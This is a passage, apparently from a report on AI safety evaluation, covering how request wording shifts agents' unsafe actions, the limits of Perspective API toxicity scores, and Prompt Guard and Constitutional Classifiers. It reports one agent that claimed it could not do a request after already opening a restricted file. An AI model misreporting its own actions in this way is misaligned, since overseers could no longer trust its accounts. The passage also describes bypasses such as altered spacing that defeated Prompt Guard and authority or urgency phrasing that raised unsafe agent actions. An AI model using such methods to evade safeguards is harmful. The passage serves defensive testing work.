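Averages over models can hide changes, as averages over requests can. Gringras tested a system that splits a question between several model calls, most of which never receive the answer options. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the average safety score changed by only 0.4 points, although Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

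### Korean request forms in agents

*Same Intent, Different Actions* (Kim, 2026) examines how wording affects agents. Kim adapted 52 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks from AgentHarm into Korean and wrote each task in a neutral form and five variants. Each variant added a fixed phrase that made the request polite, indirect or urgent, cited a superior's authority, or offered to take responsibility. Kim gave each of three Qwen3 models every prompt three times with simulated tools and three times without.

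Kim recorded no unsafe replies in any form when the model had no tools. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because a program scored the replies by searching for typical phrases of refusal and compliance. When Zhou and colleagues tried a similar phrase search on their own data, it marked less than 1% of replies unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones their judge had found. When the model had tools, Kim used a stronger measure, checking whether the agent's actions broke a safety rule of the simulated environment.

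| Model | Unsafe, neutral form | Unsafe, urgent form | Tasks unsafe in the worst single control form | Tasks unsafe in any of four control forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0% | 5.8% | 4 of 52 | 4 of 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9% | 10.3% | 7 of 52 | 8 of 52 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 15.4% | 12 of 52 | 21 of 52 |

Urgency had the highest unsafe rate for all three models, but the urgent phrase also included an instruction to leave procedural checks until later, which changes the request itself. The last two columns come from a follow-up that removed such instructions and compared the reworded urgent and authority forms with neutral phrases of similar length. Urgency still had higher unsafe rates than its neutral match, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Of the six comparisons, only authority on Qwen3-14B was significant at the 5% level, before any correction for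 multiple tests. For harmful tasks, the agent also received a label naming the request form, which could have caused some of the differences.

Qwen3-32B's rise from 12 tasks to 21 resembles Zhou and colleagues' any-form result, but it was measured without their control for chance. Each form had three runs at temperature 0.7, so four forms gave the model 12 chances to fail on each task instead of three. Twelve runs of a single form might also have produced failures on some of the nine extra tasks.

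The harmless tasks showed much larger differences. Qwen3-8B completed 11.5% of them in the neutral form and 94.2% when the user offered to take responsibility. Qwen3-32B did best of the three models in the neutral form, but Qwen3-8B had the highest average over all six forms, so the ranking depended on which wordings were used.

### A test with several forms

These studies suggest a procedure for a developer who wants to know how much a safety result depends on form:

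1. Choose the requests and write every version in advance, so that all models receive identical text. Include the languages and layouts that users and software will send, and make some versions with different tools.
2. Have someone check that each version still asks for the same thing, preferably not the judge that will score the replies. Report results with and without the versions that fail.
3. Write a harmless counterpart for each request on the same topic and put it through the same changes. A model that refuses everything in an unfamiliar form would otherwise look safe.
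4. Send the original wording as many times as there are forms, at the temperature the product will use, and score every repeat. Do this for each model and for the harmless requests too.
5. Keep the judge's instructions fixed and publish them. Compare the judge with human labels in every form, because it may be less accurate in some languages or layouts.
6. For agents, score the actions as well as the written reply. In one of Kim's runs, Qwen3-8B said it couldn't carry out a request after it had already opened a restricted file.

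The repeats in step 4 make it possible to separate wording from chance:

effect of wording = any-form rate over *k* forms − any-run rate over *k* runs of the original

The any-run rate is the share of requests with at least one unsafe reply among the repeats. For DeepSeek-V3, it was 18.9%, the same as for a single run, so the effect of wording was 25.1 − 18.9 = 6.2 points. If the repeats had raised the any-run rate to 23%, the effect of wording would have been only about 2 points.

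The developer should report both the average failure rate across forms and the any-form rate. The average estimates how often a model fails if users choose among the forms about equally. The any-form rate is the share of requests on which the model fails in at least one form, which matters more when somebody is willing to rephrase. It should always be reported with the number of forms and runs, since a model that fails on 20% of requests over five forms is very different from one that fails on 20% over fifty.

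The same texts can test a moderation filter, though none of these studies did that. A filter that uses an English word list may catch the original request and miss its Chinese translation, even if the chat model refuses both.

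## Perspective API and the limits of toxicity scores

In 2017 Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service that scores how toxic a text is likely to seem to readers. Jigsaw will close it on 31 December 2026. The service was for moderating online comments, but AI researchers also used it to clean training data and to grade the text that language models produce. Many researchers treated a low score as a sign of safety, although the score measures rudeness and a dangerous request can be polite.

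Google's *When computers learn to swear* announced Perspective. At the time, moderators at The New York Times were reviewing about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the newspaper allowed comments on only about 10% of its articles. Google hoped Perspective would help them sort comments faster. That September, Fortune (2017) reported that The Guardian also used the tool, and that critics thought it could promote the sexism and racism Google wanted to reduce. According to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*, more than 1,000 partners have used Perspective, it is used almost two billion times a day, and the Times tripled the number of articles open to comments.

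### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective takes a piece of text and returns scores between 0 and 1. The main one measures toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave the discussion. Separate scores cover insults, profanity, threats and attacks on a person's identity.

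A Perspective score estimates how likely a reader is to find the text toxic, so a score of 0.8 means about eight readers in ten would. Because it doesn't measure severity, a mild insult that everybody recognises can score higher than a vicious one that half the readers miss.

Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, describe how Jigsaw turned human judgements into training data:

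1. Jigsaw collected comments, including some from Wikipedia's discussion pages.
2. At least ten paid online workers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They had passed a short test, and they saw the comment without the conversation around it.
3. Jigsaw combined the ratings into a single label for the comment.
4. A neural network learned which words and combinations of words went with which labels.

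Combining the raters' answers into one label loses information about who disagreed. If seven raters call a comment toxic and three don't, the label doesn't record whether those three were the only ones who shared the writer's dialect. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* reports that personalised models raised accuracy by 86% for individual raters, which suggests that one label per comment poorly reflects many people's judgements.

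Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive someone away, while the raters' instructions accepted either. A rude joke that is unlikely to drive anyone away is therefore toxic under the instructions but not under the definition.

### Turning a score into a decision

Perspective returns only a number, and the website decides what to do with it, usually by choosing a threshold. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how Talk, a commenting system for news sites, used a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scored above the threshold, Talk warned the writer, who could change it before posting. Talk published the new version if it scored below the threshold and otherwise held it for a moderator.

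Suppose somebody writes "Your idea is stupid", sees the warning and changes it to "I don't think your idea would work". The new comment expresses the same opinion in different words. In a comment section this is a success, because the original wording was the problem.

Jigsaw's research group, Conversation AI, advised against using scores to remove comments automatically because "the models make too many errors". It suggested using them to help moderators choose what to read, or to let readers filter what they see.

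Researchers had no moderator to make the final decision, so their results depended on the threshold they chose. *Optimus* (2025) counted text as toxic from a score of 0.5, while other studies used 0.7, so a reply that scored 0.6 would count as toxic only under the lower threshold. Hartmann and colleagues found that many studies didn't report a threshold.

### Different mistakes from a word list

According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw's AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily*, Jigsaw claimed that Perspective was more accurate than any keyword blacklist. That's plausible for comments, because a classifier can use the words around a listed term. But the classifier also makes mistakes that a word list doesn't. The table uses a hypothetical list containing "idiot" and "stupid". Its results are expected rather than measured, except for the third message.

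| Message | Keyword list | Toxicity classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Do you have *The Idiot* by Dostoevsky? | False alarm | Should pass it |
| People like you shouldn't be allowed near books. | Miss | Should flag it |
| I am a gay man. | Passes it | False alarm in early versions of Perspective |
| What a clever question. Did you write it all by yourself? | Miss | Probably a miss |

Jigsaw itself published the false alarm in the third row. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* traces such errors to the training data, in which most comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were labelled toxic. The model learned to treat identity words as a cue for toxicity, much as the models in Shaib's experiments learned to rely on a sentence pattern. Jigsaw drew up a list of 51 identity terms and added harmless Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data. Rieder and Skop note that this works well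 for the listed terms, but someone has to choose them.

Perspective's scores also vary with language and dialect. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. They also cite evidence that Perspective scores harmless African-American English too high and misses hatred that depends on background knowledge.

Where a text is cut off can affect its toxicity score. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) warn that cutting a model's output after a fixed number of tokens can split the last word and cause a false alarm, for example by reducing "assistant" to "ass". Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation left out this limit.

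### False alarms when abuse is rare

A classifier with a low error rate can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the town's assistant receives 100,000 messages, of which 500 (0.5%) are abusive, and the developer compares two thresholds.

| Illustrative result | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of abusive messages flagged | 90% | 60% |
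| Share of other messages flagged | 5% | 1% |
| Abusive messages flagged | 450 | 300 |
| Abusive messages missed | 50 | 200 |
| Other messages flagged by mistake | 4,975 | 995 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 8.3% | 23.2% |

The last row comes from this formula:

share of flags that are correct = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Here *p* is the share of messages that are abusive, *r* is the share of abusive messages flagged, and *f* is the share of other messages flagged. At the lower threshold, 450 of 5,425 flags are correct. On a test set where half the messages were abusive, 94.7% of the same classifier's flags would be correct.

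Whether 8.3% is acceptable depends on how the flagged messages are handled. A moderator can find 450 of the 500 abusive messages by reading 5,425 instead of 100,000, which saves a lot of work. But automatically deleting every flagged message would also remove nearly 5,000 that aren't abusive.

Perspective's scores need the same correction. Welbl and colleagues describe them as calibrated probabilities, while Hartmann and colleagues call them uncalibrated because Jigsaw adjusted them on a collection that was half toxic. Both descriptions can be right, since a probability that is accurate for that collection won't be accurate where abuse is rare. In that collection, a score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a message is abusive. In the town's traffic, the starting odds are 1 to 199 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 4 to 199, or a probability of about 2%. This assumes that the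 town's abusive and harmless messages each resemble those in Jigsaw's collection.

Welbl and colleagues applied several methods to make a language model less toxic and had people rate its output. With the strongest methods, the raters judged most of the texts that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Toxic output had become rare, so false positives made up a larger share of the high-scoring texts. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

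An accurate estimate of performance requires test data that resembles real traffic. *HateDay* (2024) randomly sampled 240,000 tweets posted on a single day, covering eight languages and four countries. According to Hartmann and colleagues' summary, Perspective detected hate speech very poorly on this data, though still better than the academic models.

### Rude text and dangerous requests

A toxicity classifier can miss harmful text because it misinterprets it. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) examined replies by Robert, a chatbot in China. Perspective gave the replies low average scores for toxicity and insult, but the researchers read them and found some that joked along with users who had mentioned self-harm or despair. The harm depended on the tone and the rest of the conversation, but Perspective did not have that context and was not very sensitive to humour. Better training data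 and access to the preceding messages might help a classifier with such cases.

A different problem arises even when the toxicity score is accurate. Suppose the town's assistant receives the message "Good morning! Could you kindly help me read my neighbour's private emails?" Nobody would leave a discussion because of its tone, so a score close to 0 is right. "When does your stupid library open?" should score much higher, although answering it would do no harm. The developer wants to block the first message and answer the second, but the second has the higher toxicity score.

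More training data with the same kind of labels wouldn't help, because even a perfect toxicity classifier would return the share of readers who find a text toxic, and for the polite request that share is near zero. Lowering the threshold doesn't work either, because a threshold low enough to catch this request would also catch equally polite questions about opening hours. To separate the two kinds of request, the developer needs a classifier trained on labels for what a request would lead to, or for whatever else has to be prevented. Prompt Guard does this for prompt attacks, and Constitutional Classifiers do it for whole conversations.

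Toxicity scores can also match poorly with ratings of other kinds of bad language, such as incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study that compared toxicity scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human ratings of political incivility. Even at the best threshold, the F1 score was 0.33 out of 1. Some of the disagreement could be ordinary error, but some may arise because a politician can be uncivil without sounding toxic.

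Toxicity scores are still useful for assessing civility. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used Perspective to check that a GPT-4.1 chatbot remained polite in simulated conversations with hostile and friendly users. No reply scored above 0.27, and the study treated anything below 0.30 as not toxic. These scores are reasonable evidence that the chatbot was polite, but they don't show whether its advice was safe.

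Deployed products still make this kind of check. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* describes a service that by default scores everything its language models generate and returns a flag if it detects toxicity. The flag is useful to a company that wants to keep abusive language out of its replies, but a reply without a flag is not necessarily safe in other respects.

### How research came to depend on it

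Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 50 to measure online discussion, 29 to filter training data and 61 to evaluate language models. The remaining 18 were critiques. When papers used Perspective to measure discussion, filter data or evaluate models, any error in its scores became part of their findings.

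Some of these papers used the toxicity score to measure hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models, without saying that it measures something else. Hartmann and colleagues consider this the most serious misuse. Their review doesn't count how many papers did this, so it shows that the practice recurs but not how common it is.

Jigsaw also retrained the model without telling all its users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to test whether a model continues them with toxic text. When they scored the same openings with a later version, around 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the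 ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. A developer who compared a new model's score with an old published one could easily have mistaken the effect of a Perspective update for an improvement in safety.

Updating a classifier is sensible because slang and insults change, but users couldn't choose a version or find out which one had produced a score. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to repeat the measurements at all.

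Errors were harder still to notice when Perspective both filtered a model's training data and graded the finished model. Suppose it wrongly flags harmless posts in a particular dialect:

1. The developer removes the flagged posts from the training data.
2. The model sees less of the dialect and becomes worse at understanding and writing it.
3. Perspective scores the model's output. The model avoids the dialect, so it gets a better score.

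Nothing in this process reveals the original mistake. The evaluation rewards the model for it.

Welbl and colleagues provide evidence for parts of this loop. Their strictest filter removed every document that scored above 0.05, leaving 22% of them. The resulting model was worse at predicting text in general, and the decline was larger for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. They also had the unfiltered model continue tweets in both dialects. By Perspective's scores, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 was 72% for African-American English and 59% for the other dialect. Human raters gave the two sets nearly the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. With only 100 samples in each set, the comparison could have missed a modest real difference, but the raters' scores do not support a gap as large as Perspective's.

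Filtering still has some use despite the loop. Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, which is a check independent of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how much the loop amplifies errors. They add that Perspective's faults are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the many criticisms don't show that it was worse than competitors that disclosed less.

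### Testing a classifier for shortcuts

The word "gay" became a false cue because of an accident in the training data, and users discovered it only after the launch. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for such cues, which they call spurious features or shortcuts. Their program works in four stages:

1. A language model (GPT-4o) reads samples of the training data without labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as a test for frequent use of "you".
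2. The program runs the tests on 5,000 examples and keeps the patterns that occur much more often with one label. The association has to hold again in a separate part of the data.
3. It checks whether the classifier tends to predict that label when the pattern is present but the label is wrong.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern and keep the meaning, a second language model checks the meaning, and the program measures how the classifier's prediction changes.

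The last stage tests for cause:

Δ*p* = *p*(label | edited text) − *p*(label | original text)

If a classifier gives a comment a 70% probability of being toxic, and 30% after the repeated "you" is removed, Δ*p* is −40 points. Correlation in the data can't establish that the repetition affects the score, because a classifier may not use a pattern that is available to it.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied all four stages to BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models that developers often train as classifiers. They didn't test Perspective. On CivilComments, a public set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the program reduced 1,695 suggestions to ten patterns, and both classifiers relied on all ten when the edits removed several together. These are some of the results for BERT:

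| Pattern removed | Change in predicted probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Words for sexual orientation | −49.4 points |
| Religious words | −43.0 points |
| Frequent "you" | −39.7 points |
| Interjections | −24.3 points |
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 points |

These figures are upper limits for each pattern, since one edit could remove several patterns at once. When the program tried to remove only interjections, the results didn't confirm an effect on BERT. It's also debatable whether "idiot" is a shortcut, since an insult is part of what makes a comment toxic and a classifier ought to respond to it. The identity words are much clearer examples of shortcuts.

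A strong correlation didn't always lead to a confirmed effect. A second task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The pattern with the strongest association was a word like "always" in the first sentence and one like "never" in the second, but the program couldn't confirm that either classifier relied on it. The test may have been too small, since only 27 edited pairs were available and the average prediction moved by 7.4 points in the expected direction.

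Ravuru and Srivastava then used the confirmed patterns to retrain BERT's last layer on balanced groups of comments. Average accuracy on CivilComments fell from 92.6% to 91.0%, so the original classifier looks better by that measure, but accuracy in the worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%. The groups combine eight identities with the two labels.

The study's findings on layout come from a separate part, in which the researchers ran the first two stages on RewardBench2, a set of replies that people had preferred or rejected. In the section on staying on topic, replies with more than three bullet points had about six times the odds of being rejected. In the safety section, replies with at least eight line breaks had about twice the odds. This part of the study involved no classifier, so it did not test whether one relies on either pattern. A classifier trained on such data could learn layout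 as a cue, and running the remaining stages would show whether it had.

A test of the town's toxicity classifier might start with "Bring your card, a pen and the form" and put the three items on separate lines. The meaning is the same, so a consistent change in score over many such pairs would be evidence that the classifier responds to line breaks. The developer should make the same change to rude messages, because a layout that lowers their scores can make the classifier miss them. GPT-4o can only suggest patterns it can write as code, so the method covers line breaks and list items but not topic or style.

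### After the shutdown

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives two reasons for the closure: there is less demand for a standalone tool now that AI has advanced, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems. It offers no direct help with migration and refers users to "various tools" that Perspective inspired, without naming any.

Discourse, a forum system that had its own Perspective plugin, points its users to a general language model that sorts posts by instructions each community can adapt. This can address the mismatch between rudeness and danger, because a community can instruct the model to flag dangerous requests even when they are polite. Results still depend on the model and on how the instructions are worded. One user found Gemini Flash 2.0 no longer good enough for their forum, and wording also affected the results in Zhang's tests of a safety judge.

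Among the obvious replacements for Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues found none with both a fixed version and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data, covers seven languages compared with Perspective's eighteen, and tends to score swearing as toxic regardless of tone. OpenAI's free moderation service has thirteen categories, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. With guard models such as Llama Guard, whoever writes the policy prompt decides what counts as harmful, and few people track versions of that prompt.

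They recommend classifiers with published weights and fixed versions for new projects, and human labels where possible. They also recommend that anyone who uses a language model as a judge publish its settings and instructions. In the longer term, they want research institutions to jointly fund and govern a service that reports its accuracy for each language, takes the conversation into account and shows how far people disagree about a text. They haven't built or costed one. They have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can compare a successor with it, and have asked Jigsaw to release its model versions and rating guidelines.

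A website that switches from Perspective to another classifier can't keep its old threshold, because a score of 0.8 means something different on the new one. *ShareChat* (2025) ran Detoxify and OpenAI's service on the same chatbot conversations, and their results diverged depending on whether the user or the assistant had written the text. Until 31 December, a developer can score a sample of real messages with both Perspective and its replacement, have people label the messages where the results conflict, and choose the new threshold based on the errors that matter on that site.

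## Prompt Guard and Constitutional Classifiers

Meta's Prompt Guard and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on labels for something other than rudeness. Prompt Guard looks for prompt attacks, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions or safety training. Constitutional Classifiers look for help with a few very dangerous subjects, such as chemical weapons, in users' messages and the model's replies. Early versions of both missed harmful text in forms that the protected model could still understand. There is better evidence that Anthropic's fixes work than that Meta's do, mainly because Anthropic paid people to attack the fixed systems.

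### Single letters in the first Prompt Guard

Meta released Prompt Guard in July 2024. It is a small classifier, fine-tuned from Microsoft's mDeBERTa, that checks text before the main model receives it. Researchers at the security company Robust Intelligence found that altered spacing and punctuation cut its detection of 450 malicious prompts from 100% to 0.2%, according to SC Magazine's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*.

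To find the cause, the company's researcher Aman Priyanshu compared Prompt Guard with the original mDeBERTa. Both models have a row of numbers for every token, and fine-tuning changes some rows more than others:

change in a token = average of |number after fine-tuning − number before|

If a row went from (0.2, 0.5, −0.1) to (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), the three differences would be 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, and the change would be 0.3. The rows for words such as "poem" and "news" had changed a lot, while those for single English letters had hardly changed. Fine-tuning mostly adjusts the rows of tokens that occur in the training examples, so Meta's examples probably contained few isolated letters. The comparison fits the failure well but doesn't prove the cause, because a classifier also learns in its later layers.

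The gap was dangerous because the protected models could still read the text. ChatGPT and Claude both understood an altered instruction and refused it, but a model with weaker safety training might have followed it.

All 450 prompts were malicious, so a classifier that flagged everything would also have scored 100%. In Meta's own later measurements, the first Prompt Guard caught only 21.2% of attacks when its threshold was set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless prompts.

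Meta acknowledged the fault and began work on a fix. Its model card, *Prompt Guard 86M*, argues that the classifier is usually worth deploying despite its limits, because less motivated attackers reuse well-known phrases that are easy to detect, and because a successful attack has to get past both the classifier and the model. Priyanshu concluded that companies should test such tools thoroughly and use several layers of protection. Both can be right, since Meta's first point is about people who copy known attacks and Priyanshu's test is about someone who adapts to the filter.

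### What Meta changed in Prompt Guard 2

Meta now tells developers to move to the second version of Prompt Guard. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes changes to the tokenizer, the labels and the training objective.

The new tokenizer resists inserted whitespace and fragmented words, so the classifier itself does some of what input cleaning would otherwise do beforehand. The first version had a separate label for text that might make a model follow instructions unintentionally, which Meta found too broad to be useful. The second version labels text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the result would be harmful. A web page that simply tells any assistant reading it to add a weather report might therefore pass.

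The new training objective uses a quantity called energy. In its usual form, with raw scores *a* and *b* for the two labels, it is:

energy = −log(*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)

A prompt with raw scores of 10 and 0 has an energy of about −10, and one with scores of 2 and 0 has about −2.1. Meta's modified version penalises large negative energies on harmless training prompts, which discourages the classifier from becoming too sure of what harmless text looks like. Meta credits this change for most of the improvement on its private benchmark:

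| | AUROC, English | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.987 | 21.2% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.998 | 97.5% | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 0.995 | 88.7% | 19.3 ms |

AUROC barely moved because it covers every threshold, and the gain is concentrated in the narrow range where false alarms are rare, which is the range that matters in deployment. But the card reports no test on text with altered spacing, so it doesn't show how well the new tokenizer fixes the original fault.

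*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) later tested the 86M version on injections aimed at agents, with less favourable results. The classifier's AUROC was 0.93, so it usually scored attacks above harmless text, but at the default threshold it caught only 13.6% of them. Fine-tuning on similar attacks raised detection, but it also raised the false alarm rate on Wikipedia text from 0% to 47%, while the rate for every other source stayed at or below 3%. The classifier may have partly learned to recognise the kind of page instead of the attack.

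*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) examines false alarms more closely, using harmless prompts about security, such as explanations of how prompt injection works. Its main findings concern detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves, one from the same DeBERTa family as Prompt Guard. A detector with an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data still flagged about a third of 872 harmless prompts from public collections. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on those prompts.

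Adding harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on prompts written to the researchers' own guidelines, but many remained on the public prompts. Developers are therefore likely to overestimate how well a fix works if they test it on examples made in the same way as the training data. The researchers chose these prompts to provoke errors, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer errors.

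### Layers that miss the same requests

Meta's argument about two layers depends on how much their failures overlap. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a guard misses 10%, 1% get through when the failures are independent. If the guard misses exactly the requests that the model answers, 10% get through, the same as without a guard.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) found a large overlap. Llama Guard 3, another Meta guard model, caught about 5% of 105 harmful requests that the protected model had answered. The researchers then retrained it on sets of related requests:

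| Llama Guard 3 | Answered harmful requests caught | Harmless indirect requests flagged | Harmless XSTest prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Trained on harmful sets | 99.0% | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| Harmless sets added | 90.5% | 1.3% | 29.6% |
| More examples and distillation added | 90.2% | 0.8% | 13.3% |

The 4.8% detection rate covers only requests that had already got past the model, so it is the relevant rate for a second layer but not a general one. Retraining closed most of the gap, but even the best retrained version flagged eight times as many XSTest prompts as the original did.

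### Written policies and varied examples

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a way to produce training data that covers many forms from the start. It begins with a constitution, a written policy that lists restricted and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the restricted list includes obtaining controlled chemicals, and the permitted list includes school chemistry and common medicines. The permitted list is essential for limiting false refusals. Anthropic then builds the classifiers in four steps:

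1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests for each category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Other steps translate and paraphrase these examples, vary the system message, and put them into the formats of known jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training).
3. A model generates further attacks, including long prompts and conversations with several turns.
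4. Anthropic adds a large pool of harmless text and fine-tunes Claude models on the result.

The second step addresses the weakness in the first Prompt Guard by training the classifier on the same meaning in many forms. Detection generally improved as the researchers added more kinds of rewriting. It also improved with the size of the classifier, perhaps partly because a larger classifier can interpret more of the text that the protected model can.

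One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the reply as the model writes it. After each token, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. The service stops the reply if any estimate passes the threshold, so the decision depends on the highest estimate so far:

score after token *t* = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₜ)

If the estimates are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and the threshold is 0.6, the reply stops at the third token, even if the fourth estimate would have been 0.3. Training starts with the separate estimates and gradually moves to the highest estimate so far, because using the highest estimate from the beginning can make training unstable.

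### A strict prototype and a usable system

The 2025 results come from two systems, and it is easy to attribute the best figures from both to one.

| | Prototype | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers made from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Test | Human attackers, about 4,720 hours | Automated jailbreak attempts |
| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Success fell from 86% to under 5% |
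| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the prototype and estimates that 183 were active. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a subject. Participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Of 113 reports, nine succeeded on more than six questions and none on all ten. When the answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no report succeeded on more than five.

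The earlier version refused 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it much easier to defend than a usable system. The later version was usable and needed 23.7% more computing, but it didn't go through the same human test. It added about 19 refusals across the 5,000 conversations used to measure its refusal rate, and the increase was more noticeable among questions about chemistry.

Some of the prototype's highest-scoring reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to mention many of the expected facts. Another report first looked like a complete success, but it resulted from a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had correctly flagged a reply.

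### Reading the reply with the prompt

Checking the reply helps when the form of a prompt hides its purpose. Suppose the town's assistant must not reveal the winner of a library prize before Friday. A resident might ask in a form that the assistant understands but the input classifier doesn't. If the assistant names the winner in a plain sentence, the output classifier only has to recognise the name. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's human test, 14% succeeded against a model with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

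A reply can also be meaningless without its prompt. If the resident asks, "Did Ana or Ben win?" and the assistant answers, "The second one", a classifier that receives only the answer has nothing to detect. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could exploit this, and that the input classifier could miss a harmful purpose spread across a long prompt. They replaced the separate input and output checks with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt as the model writes.

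Reading both has a drawback, because a suspicious prompt can make a harmless reply look harmful. In tests by Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, the prompt changed the verdict on a reply in about 30% of cases for WildGuard and several other guards. It did so in 6% of cases for the researchers' own guard, which compares how well the reply fits each label:

score = log *p*(reply | prompt, unsafe) − log *p*(reply | prompt, safe)

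A positive score means "unsafe" explains the reply better. This guard has to account for every word of the reply, so it is less able to rely on one alarming phrase in the prompt. Its average F1 score was almost the same as WildGuard's (84.9 versus 84.8), but it passed 87.9% of harmless prompts with alarming words, compared with 77.0% for WildGuard.

*TRACE* (2026) reports that most guards are also less accurate on replies than on prompts, and less accurate still on a model's written reasoning. An added output check may therefore be less accurate than the input check.

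### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the separate input and output classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues added a cheaper first stage that sends only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier:

average cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

Here *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the compute used by the two stages, and *e* is the share of traffic that reaches the second. The first version used a small model that needed a third as much compute as the second stage and passed on about 10% of traffic, so the total was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The final version replaced the small model with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses activations the protected model has already computed. The probe adds almost no compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, which brings the total to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the first version's.

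A probe also reduces the mismatch between classifier and model because it uses the protected model's own tokens and internal representation. The errors of the probe and a separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, and combining the probe with a separate classifier gave the best results. But on its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
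|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk weakness is an attack that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system had the lowest rate, but this is based on only one weakness in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the first system's rate. That is stronger evidence of improvement, although the questions, bounties and protected models also changed between tests.

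Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. But expert testers outside the bounty programme found some for the version with the small model, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the failure to find one for the final system doesn't mean that none exists.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the earlier design in 2025. Their own measurement of the earlier design, 0.073%, is a fairer baseline and makes the improvement much smaller. The reduction in compute is the larger achievement. If the earlier design still added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, the final one would add less than 1%.

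### Encoded answers and tool calls

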